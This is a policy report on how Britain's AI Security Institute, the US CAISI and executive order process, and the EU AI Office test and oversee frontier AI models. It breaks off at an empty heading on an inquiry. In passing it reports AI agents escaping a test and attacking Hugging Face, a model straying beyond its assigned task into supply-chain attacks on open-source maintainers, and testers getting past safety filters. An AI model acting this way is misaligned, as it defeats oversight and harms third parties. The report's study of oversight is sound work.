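### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most advanced AI models. That November it made the taskforce a permanent AI Safety Institute, to coincide with the first international AI safety summit. At the summit, leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons, and would not deal with bias or free speech.

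Kyle did not need Parliament's consent, because no act of Parliament had created the institute. It is a research organisation inside a government department, and ministers could cut its budget or close it just as easily. Its website lists it under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, though the government has since reorganised its departments.

In 2025 the institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, roughly four times as many as METR lists. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with bringing top technical people into government for less than companies would pay them. It adds that ten other countries have set up similar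 bodies, often with British help.

The government funds the institute and also wants AI companies to invest in Britain. On the day it announced the institute's new name, it announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict between promoting an industry and checking its safety, although the institute, unlike the commission, doesn't license anything.

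### No right to see a model

In *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026, the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of MPs states that the institute is not a regulator and that Britain has no law on the safety of frontier AI. Under the voluntary system, a developer can decline to share a new model or to report an accident. It can also release a model that it assesses more favourably than the institute does.

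The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of power to halt a model's deployment and weak controls on training and internal deployment. If a British developer's agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, the institute would have no right to investigate.

Labour promised before the 2024 election to bring in binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. That November, Kyle said a bill would make their testing agreements legally binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. Two years later there was still no such law.

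The legislation closest to AI oversight in autumn 2026 was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) describes planned amendments that would tighten the rules on when operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, must report AI-related breaches. The amendments would not give the institute access to models.

Other proposals go much further but lack the government's support. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Parliament's human rights committee wants an AI safety law and a new oversight body "with teeth", according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety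 law* (Woollacott, 2026). Governments normally answer select committee reports within two months, so ministers should respond to the committee's report, *Guardrails for growth*, around January 2027.

A British law would have limited reach because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer might then launch elsewhere first. Google DeepMind, based in London, would find such a law harder to avoid. The institute can test a model without permission if anyone can download its weights, but no authority can withdraw a model once its weights have been released.

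### How the institute tests a model

A test starts when the developer gives the institute access to a version of the model, often before release. For tests of hacking ability, the developer may switch off the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests. The institute can then measure what the model can do without them. This matters because someone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards, and a clever user might get round them.

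The testers begin with short exercises that each require one skill. They then put the model in a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network where it must combine many skills over hours or days without human help. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a 32-step range that the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

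The institute tests safeguards separately, by trying to get round them. Its published evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 covered exercises, ranges and safeguards, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. For GPT-6 Astra, the institute also examined whether the model stays within its assigned task. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that independent tests found cases where the model went outside that task.

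The institute gives its findings directly to the developer, so that the developer can act on them before release. It can also share them with the rest of government. The public sees only what the institute chooses to publish, usually later. The detailed terms on which developers share their models are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much a company can influence what is published. The institute has said since it was founded that it does not certify any model as safe, which reduces the risk of false assurance.

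For example, the institute began testing an early copy of GPT-6.2 Astra on 10 November 2026 and finished three days later. OpenAI launched the model within about a week, and the institute published its report on 1 December. By then, customers had been using the model for about two weeks.

### The Zero Energy range

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the institute's hardest range, Zero Energy, which is meant to test whether a model can break into a well-designed company network that has no deliberately planted way in. Earlier ranges had a weak point for models to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the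 design.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

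The model succeeded in all twelve runs, so its true success rate under these conditions is probably above 78%, though it may be below 100%. A model with a 78% success rate would succeed in twelve independent runs in a row about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Even a 78% success rate would be high enough to concern network operators.

The test conditions matter more than the number of runs. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that the models' safeguards were disabled, so the results do not reflect what an ordinary customer could do. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a large company would have staff watching for intruders. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended. If the error was present in every run, repeating the test cannot show how much it helped. Still, the older model failed every time, so the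 network was not simply easy, and the two newer models did original security research during the test.

OpenAI had already rated both Astra models "Critical" for hacking. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra Model Raises Autonomous Cyberattack Concerns* explains that a model reaches this level if it can independently create attacks on previously unknown flaws in hardened, real-world systems. The institute concluded that its results support the rating, which therefore no longer depends only on OpenAI's own tests. The range alone could not have shown that the models reach this level, because a simulated network without defenders is not quite a real-world system.

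In this case the institute agreed with a company that had already given its own model the most serious rating. The voluntary system would face a harder test if a company rated its model "High" and the institute thought it was "Critical". The company could then release the model with weaker safeguards, and the institute could do little except publish its disagreement.

Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's two directors, wrote of Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." A range that the best models always beat cannot measure how much better their successors are. The institute will have to build a harder one, and if that takes another five months, several new models may be released before it is ready.

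### The dispute over who tests first

In September 2026 the institute lost access to some new American models. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share them with Britain until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September and traced it to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

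De Zoete publicly acknowledged that the institute had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, the only model it is confirmed to have missed. Anthropic had announced that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and said it was working with the US government to widen access to partners at home and abroad. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) also links the request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All three had launched on 22 September, two days before Politico's report. Neither company confirmed withholding them.

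A senior American official told Politico that the US came first because the developers were American companies, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model." The stated aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. That is reasonable for a model that can find unknown flaws in software, and each additional tester is another possible target for thieves. The argument is stronger for Mythos 5.1, which was not on general sale, than for models the public could already use. But even for those models, the institute would normally have wanted a version without safeguards, which the public could not get.

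British ministers mostly worked in private. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, lobbied the White House, and on 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) notes that Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately comment. On 12 October, Narayan was due to say in a speech that the leading AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves.

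OpenAI was sharing unreleased models again by 10 November, when the institute began testing GPT-6.2 Astra. It is less clear whether Anthropic had resumed. The December report covers only OpenAI's models, and the institute says it expects to test other developers' models in future.

A request from the White House, without a legal order, seems to have been enough for Anthropic, which depends on good relations with its own government. A British law requiring access might not have helped, since a company facing conflicting demands from the two governments would probably have obeyed Washington. Britain regained access through diplomacy and could lose it again the same way.

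### Expertise without power

Developers have fixed faults that the institute found. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards meant to stop people using its models to make biological weapons. Some reports led to engineering fixes, and others to changes in enforcement or further training of the filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic said the same month that it had redesigned its safeguards because British and American government testers had found a way around them.

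Both accounts come from the companies, which benefit from looking responsive. But the accounts are specific, and a developer has good reason to fix weaknesses in its filters. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before developers released the models, though that figure does not show how many were fixed.

Such repairs are usually cheap. Fixing a dangerous ability is harder than fixing a filter, and no developer is publicly known to have cancelled or long delayed a profitable release because of the institute's findings. Publishing a result like Zero Energy puts less pressure on a developer than revealing that it broke a promise would, since customers may take the result as proof that the model is powerful.

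The results are probably more useful to people who have to defend themselves. After the Zero Energy tests, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. The institute has also shared its evaluation software with other testers, and non-profit groups in several countries now use it.

The institute can also speak frankly to ministers. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), published on 30 November, its directors warned that current safety research methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham told MPs the same day that AI could advance faster than human control, and called for an international agreement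 in 2027. He had already promised in September to seek common standards, so the letter probably strengthened his case more than it changed his mind.

Giving the institute legal powers could make engineers less open with it. They may tell a visiting researcher things they would hide from an inspector who could block their launch. Parliament could reduce this problem by giving the institute a right to examine models and letting ministers or a separate regulator decide whether to stop one. The MPs' committee similarly wants the government, answerable to Parliament and advised by experts, to decide how much risk is acceptable.

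## US government review of models before release

America's AI testing centre has no more legal power over developers than the British institute has. But in June 2026 its parent department made Anthropic withdraw its newest models three days after their launch. Two weeks later, OpenAI delayed the full launch of a model at officials' request.

### The testing centre at the Commerce Department

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before and after release. The Trump administration kept the testing but removed "safety" from the institute's name. In 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and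 Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as industry's main point of contact in government for testing AI. It was still called CAISI during the events of summer 2026 and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence that autumn.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls this a sharp change for a White House that had prioritized rapid innovation. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models. That count does not measure how often developers changed a model in response.

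On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. The officials reportedly included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's account, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause would last while the government carried out a new executive order, and CAISI would keep testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the report, telling the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

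Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser asking them to let CAISI publish its research as far as possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He pointed out that CAISI had used public reports to warn American businesses about security weaknesses in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

CAISI still publishes work on how to test models. In October, Scale AI released a chemistry benchmark it developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale gave about 30 frontier models 600 questions with both harmless and harmful uses. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. In November, the centre asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance on measuring how much a model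 helps its user. It is less clear whether the centre has resumed its reports on individual models.

### Executive Order 14409

The new order grew out of Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos in April 2026. The model was so good at hacking that the company at first gave it only to selected organisations, which used it to find weaknesses in their own software. Officials drafted an order giving agencies 90 days to test new models. CyberScoop reported that Trump postponed it in May, hours before the White House was due to announce the signing. Tillipman cites reports that phone calls from David Sacks and other technology figures had changed Trump's mind. Critics of the draft said it would slow American developers in their race with China. Some also feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing system.

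The version Trump signed on 2 June cut the 90 days to 30. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets out a process in four steps:

1. Several agencies develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
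2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get the model early, so that those partners can protect critical infrastructure such as banks and power companies.

The 30 days come before the first limited release, so if access stays limited to the partners for another month, the government could have the model for two months before the public does. The order adds that nothing in this process authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." Another clause prevents anyone from using the order to enforce a right against the government.

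The benchmark covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that deceived its developer, would not be a covered model on those grounds. The access period also depends on a planned release, so the order does little about internal deployment. It would not have put an official inside OpenAI when the company's agents were attacking Hugging Face. De Mooy (2026) adds in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that reviewing one model at a time misses dangers that arise when many agents work together, as OpenAI's did.

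Tillipman objects to giving the NSA the decisive role. The NSA knows more than CAISI about foreign hackers, but Tillipman thinks a civilian standards agency is better placed to run a test that affects what companies can sell. The NSA also breaks into foreign computer networks, and early access to the models best at hacking would help it do so. Like the Atomic Energy Commission, it therefore has two jobs that could conflict. The order provides for limits on how the government may use a model, but leaves the details to a framework that agencies would write later.

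The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) questions whether the government can carry out these reviews. The agency that protects civilian federal networks, one of three responsible for the new process, had lost about a third of its staff.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released the same model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had filters that blocked requests for help with hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations could use it, for defence. The company said that the US government, the British institute and others had together spent thousands of hours trying to get round Fable's safeguards before the launch.

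On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic a letter barring every foreign national from using two of its models. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the Commerce Department had used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries. Under these rules, giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, so the ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

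Business customers risked losing access to models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that a company might also need to control which of its staff could access a restricted model, and to stop its own software from automatically sending requests to that model.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the letter gave no details of the danger, which officials had described only verbally. It turned out that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's filters and used it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

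Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model tested could write the same demonstration, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models it used, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, so Amazon or the government could repeat the comparison.

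The government relaxed the ban in stages. On 26 June it let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Lutnick confirmed the decision on X.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's testers thought well of the safeguards in place when another part of their department acted against the model.

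Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, provide computing power for government tests, and quickly report any serious way to bypass its filters. Some of these commitments continued cooperation that began almost two years earlier.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Anthropic's public model was still offline. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone that day, but instead gave access to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the government had requested it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, quotes an 8 July Axios report that the administration had approved a broad launch.

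Nobody published the criteria for choosing the early partners. De Mooy, who puts the number of approved organisations at roughly 100, thinks this may be the most consequential part of the process. A bank that gets a powerful model early can repair its systems before criminals have a similar tool, but it also gets an advantage over rivals that have to wait. Smaller companies and independent researchers are less likely to know whom to ask for early access.

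The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official said it was finished. The official did not explain which measurements the government would use or how it would report the results, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

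Some companies learned more about the tests than the public did. The White House invited Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI and Google, to discuss them on 4 August. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration had largely left open-source developers out of its preview. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. CBS News found in September that the White House still had not published it.

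The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. In September, the government handed over 132 pages, and the two sides reached an agreement about producing documents. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly". Later, however, Cairncross's office declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

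The US government seems to have kept reviewing models after GPT-5.6, since it was still insisting in September on testing new ones before Britain did. Mythos 5.1 stayed restricted, but the three models that Anthropic and OpenAI launched on 22 September became generally available. Outsiders cannot tell how long the government had access to those three, or whether the companies changed anything at its request.

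### Voluntary or not

The administration maintains that the system is voluntary. The order explicitly disclaims licensing, and the White House denied in a social media post that it was conducting any oversight of AI models, according to *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the order, which Altman said "gets the balance right."

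The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Adam Conner, writing for the center, argues that the administration now sets the standard a model must meet and decides who gets it early and when the public may have it. No single step amounts to a licence, but together they have the same effect. In this account, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

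Conservatives have made related complaints. The opponents who persuaded Trump to postpone the May draft wanted less regulation, and one objection to the draft was the fear that it would become licensing in disguise. Budd supports the government's security work but wants its findings published. These critics disagree about how much power the government should have over AI, but they all dislike officials using that power without published rules.

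Tillipman expects federal purchasing to put pressure on developers to take part in the review. The main developers want to sell to the government, and an agency can give bidders a better score for taking part, then later make it a condition of the contract. The government's security programme for cloud computing began as guidance, became something firms needed in practice, and eventually became law. Contractors could also pass the requirement on to their suppliers, so it could reach a developer that never signs a federal contract. Tillipman does not cite a contract that already requires the review.

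| Tool | What officials can do | Can a developer refuse? | How can it appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Test a covered model for up to 30 days | Yes, though the NSA can still label the model | No appeal under the order |
| Export controls | Stop foreign nationals from using a model | No | Inside the Commerce Department, with limited review by courts |
| Federal purchasing | Favour or require developers that take part | Yes, at the risk of losing business | By challenging a contract decision, but probably not the classified benchmark |

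The release of GPT-5.6 fits the description of de facto licensing well. OpenAI wanted a general release, officials asked it to wait, and it released the model after they agreed. OpenAI might have faced no consequences for refusing, but the risk was easy to see because the Commerce Department had taken the best model of OpenAI's main rival off the market in a single evening two weeks earlier.

Fable 5 fits the comparison with licensing less well. Anthropic let the government test the model's safeguards before release but still had to withdraw it three days after launch. A licensed company at least knows that it may sell its product until the regulator gives a reason to stop. Anthropic had the burden of a review without that security. A formal licensing law might have protected it better, which is perhaps one reason the company asked for legislation.

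Whether developers still need approval depends on facts that the administration keeps secret. Two cases in one month show that officials could control a release when they chose to, but not that every developer now needs permission. If a company released a covered model without offering it for review and the government did nothing, that would be good evidence that the system is voluntary.

### The danger and the law

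Export controls on Fable 5 made sense only if the model gave attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere. The Amazon report, as Anthropic describes it, does not show that it did, because attackers could have used GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7 for the same job. If so, removing Fable 5 would have prevented almost no attacks.

The government may have worried that people would next find a more serious way around Fable 5's filters. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, so a method that got past all of Fable's filters would have given many people the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for trusted defenders. One small gap is some evidence that bigger ones exist, and Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a way past the filters. A pause of a few days while experts looked for bigger gaps would have been a reasonable precaution.

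Even so, a ban on foreigners was a poor way to get a pause. An American criminal could have used the same technique, and the order stopped Americans only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. It also took the model away from people who were using it to defend their systems. The government could have asked Anthropic to fix the filter and imposed the ban only if the company refused. Perhaps officials had evidence that justified moving faster, but they did not include it in their letter.

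Anthropic proposed a way to make such decisions less arbitrary. It is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale that would rate each method of getting past a model's safeguards on four points: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily other people could discover it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score low on the first point. A government could publish the score at which it would act, but it should not let companies alone decide how to rate their own products.

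The legal basis is also open to question. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave the Commerce Department power over exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. But a customer who sends a question to Fable 5 never receives the model's weights, and the department advised in 2009 that selling remote computing power is a service, not in itself an export. Officials could reply that a model's answers can contain sensitive technology, whoever owns the computer. Anthropic complied with the controls, and the department lifted them before a court settled the question.

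A court challenge would have been difficult. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from the law that normally lets companies ask a judge to overturn an agency's unreasonable decisions. A company can still claim that an agency violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, but such claims take time, and a new model may be out of date within months. Negotiating quietly was a quicker way to get Fable 5 back, so Anthropic had a strong reason to offer the government concessions, whether or not the original ban was lawful.

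The delay of GPT-5.6 had less legal basis because it was a request, which OpenAI accepted. OpenAI therefore had no official decision to appeal, and neither did the companies and researchers who had to wait for the model.

### Too weak for the developer who says no

De Mooy also argues that the framework has too little force. An executive order cannot create a new duty for private companies unless Congress has already given the president that power, so no developer has to hand over its model. The White House Accord of September did not change this, because its promises concern companies' own controls and auditors.

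The system could be both too weak and coercive, as its critics complain. Officials have the most influence over companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell to the government, employ many foreigners and run their best models on their own computers or those of large cloud companies. They would have much less influence over a small American developer that has no federal contracts and publishes its weights. American export rules generally exempt software that anyone can download. Officials have even less influence over Chinese developers. So the companies that cooperate most could face the longest delays, while a developer that avoids the government faces none.

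Another weakness is that the order relies on developers to come forward before release. The NSA could label a model as covered without the developer's consent, but it might not be able to test the model properly until it was on sale. Even export controls came three days after Fable 5's public release. A delay of that length still leaves time to limit misuse of a model that runs on the company's computers, but not of one whose weights are already public.

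These critics mostly want a law. Conner would give the executive branch clear power to restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Anthropic said on the day it lost Fable 5 that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." The MONITOR Act, a bill in the Senate, would require approval before release. A compulsory system would give the agency in charge more power, which would make safeguards against abuse more important.

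Conner gives two hypothetical examples of abuse. A president could give early access to his own party's national committee and refuse it to the other party's, or delay one company's model while allowing the release of one from a rival in which his family had invested. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts when it restricted the company's models, so outsiders have reason to ask whether it would have treated another developer the same way. It lifted the restrictions after less than three weeks, and its request to OpenAI suggests that it was not targeting only Anthropic, but outsiders would need to see the evidence behind the original decision to settle the question.

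### What could be public

Some of the secrecy is justified. If the NSA published its test questions, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and hackers would learn which attacks worry the agency. Scale AI keeps the questions in its chemistry benchmark private for a similar reason. Tillipman accepts that the tests should be confidential, but does not accept that the secrecy should extend to the standard or to ways of challenging the result.

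De Mooy suggests following the example of older export rules on encryption. The government published the key lengths at which the rules applied, so companies knew whether they needed approval, but it classified its methods for assessing products. An equivalent for AI might be the amount of computing used in training. Earlier American rules and bills used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers can estimate the amount before training starts, but it is a crude guide to danger. Better methods can produce the same abilities with less computing, and extra training after the main run can make a model much more capable with little additional computing. De Mooy would use such a threshold only to decide which models to examine more closely.

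She would also set a firm time limit. If the government had not finished its review by then, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power and explained why. The current order allows "up to 30 days" but has no rule for when the period starts or what happens if officials want longer. This default would protect companies from endless delay, but it could also let a dangerous model out because the testers were short of staff. It would work only if the testers had enough people and computing power to finish on time.

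The public does not know what level of hacking ability makes a model covered, which models have reached it, or how many reviews have ended in a delay. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is also unclear whether the framework restricts sharing models with foreign governments, the question behind Britain's dispute with Washington. Publishing yearly totals of reviews and delays would not help attackers, and it would show Congress how often officials use the system, if at all.

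Under Tillipman's alternative, CAISI would publish the standards, approved outside testers would apply them, and the NSA would supply secret threat information in a confidential annex. This division would reduce the damage if one organisation made a mistake or came under political pressure. CAISI would need more money and a basis in law, since the administration has already changed its name twice and, according to the Journal, stopped its reports on models simply by issuing an instruction.

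## The European Union's AI Office

Critics of the American system want a public law with limits that companies can challenge in court. The European Union has such a law, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Since 2 August 2026, it has let EU officials demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, test those models and fine companies that refuse.

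### Who enforces what

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and is not a separate legal entity. Under the AI Act's definition of the Office, every reference to it in the Act means the Commission.

The Act distinguishes AI models from the systems that companies build with them. National authorities check most systems, such as a program a bank uses to judge loan applications. Only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, as the law firm Orrick (2024) explains, and it delegates that work to the Office. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sees an advantage in this arrangement, because the EU left enforcement of its privacy law to national authorities, and some of them lacked staff or applied the law inconsistently.

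The division is changing. In July 2026 the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 to simplify the Act. The draft Christoph described in May would make the Office the only supervisor of AI within the largest online platforms and of systems whose maker also built the underlying model.

A scientific panel of independent experts advises the Office. The panel can send a formal alert about a dangerous model or ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, and its members can carry out evaluations, but it cannot order the Commission to act. The Office must consult a board of national representatives before it evaluates a model.

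### Which models carry extra duties

Under the Act, a company that puts a model on the EU market is a *provider*, wherever it is based. Commission guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ computing operations and it can produce language, images or video. The provider of a general-purpose model must document how the model works, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that publish a model under an open-source licence may be exempt from some of these duties.

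Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb estimates six operations per parameter (a number that training adjusts) for every token (a word or part of one) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly above the threshold. Earlier American rules and bills set their thresholds ten times higher.

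A model that passes the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider can argue that it doesn't, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law firm's blog. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on its abilities, its number of users or the tools it can operate. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, warn that wealthy companies could dispute these classifications to delay the stricter rules, and that the threshold is quickly becoming outdated as smaller models improve.

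The provider of a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that open-source models are not exempt from these duties. The Act does not require the provider to get a licence or other approval before release.

### The code of practice

The Act requires providers to reduce systemic risks but gives little detail about how. A code of practice published in July 2025 supplies much of that detail. Signatories to its safety chapter promise to keep a safety framework, send the Office a safety report on each new model around the time of its release, and, with some exceptions, let independent evaluators test it. They also promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

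Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral have signed the code, but Meta has not. Signing is optional, but the code, unlike the White House Accord, is backed by legal duties, so Meta has to show in some other way that it meets them. According to Christoph, the Commission has promised to trust signatories more and to send other companies more requests for information. It must also consider promises made under the code when it sets a fine.

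The code was written in consultation with the companies it would bind, which probably made it more practical and may have made it weaker. A company that signs can also cite the code in its defence if the Office later decides that the company's precautions were too weak.

### The enforcement powers

The Commission's online edition of the Act sets out the main powers in four articles.

| Article | What the Commission may do | Main condition |
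|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Demand documents and information | It needs them to check compliance |
| Article 92 | Evaluate a model, with access to its source code if necessary | The documents are insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| Article 93 | Ask a provider to obey the rules, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The step is "necessary and appropriate" |
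| Article 101 | Impose a fine | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

The Commission can ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk only after it has evaluated the model and found serious, substantiated cause for concern. It can hire outside experts for the evaluation. The Office may also begin by discussing the problem with the company in a "structured dialogue". If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

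The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Article 101 sets the same maximum for every breach, although Christoph gives a lower one for companies that withhold information or access.

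A fine of 3% is about 11 days' sales. A company might prefer to pay it if withdrawing a model would cost more, although the Commission could presumably fine the company again if it kept refusing. The cap is also lower, relative to current sales, for a fast-growing company. If turnover rose from €5 billion to €50 billion in a year, the maximum fine would still be €150 million, about a day's sales at the new rate.

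Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted by MLex (2026), says that the Office cannot restrict models and that fines are its strongest power. He is largely right, because Article 93 only lets the Commission request that a model be restricted, withdrawn or recalled, and the penalty for ignoring a request is a fine. He is wrong if he means that the Commission can't make such requests. Scannell adds that a restriction might achieve little if the model remained available on the internet.

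The AI Act gives a company better protection than Anthropic had when it lost Fable 5. The Commission must state the legal basis when it demands information or access. Before imposing a fine, it must give the company its preliminary findings and a chance to reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, and it can review the Commission's other decisions under the Act.

### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

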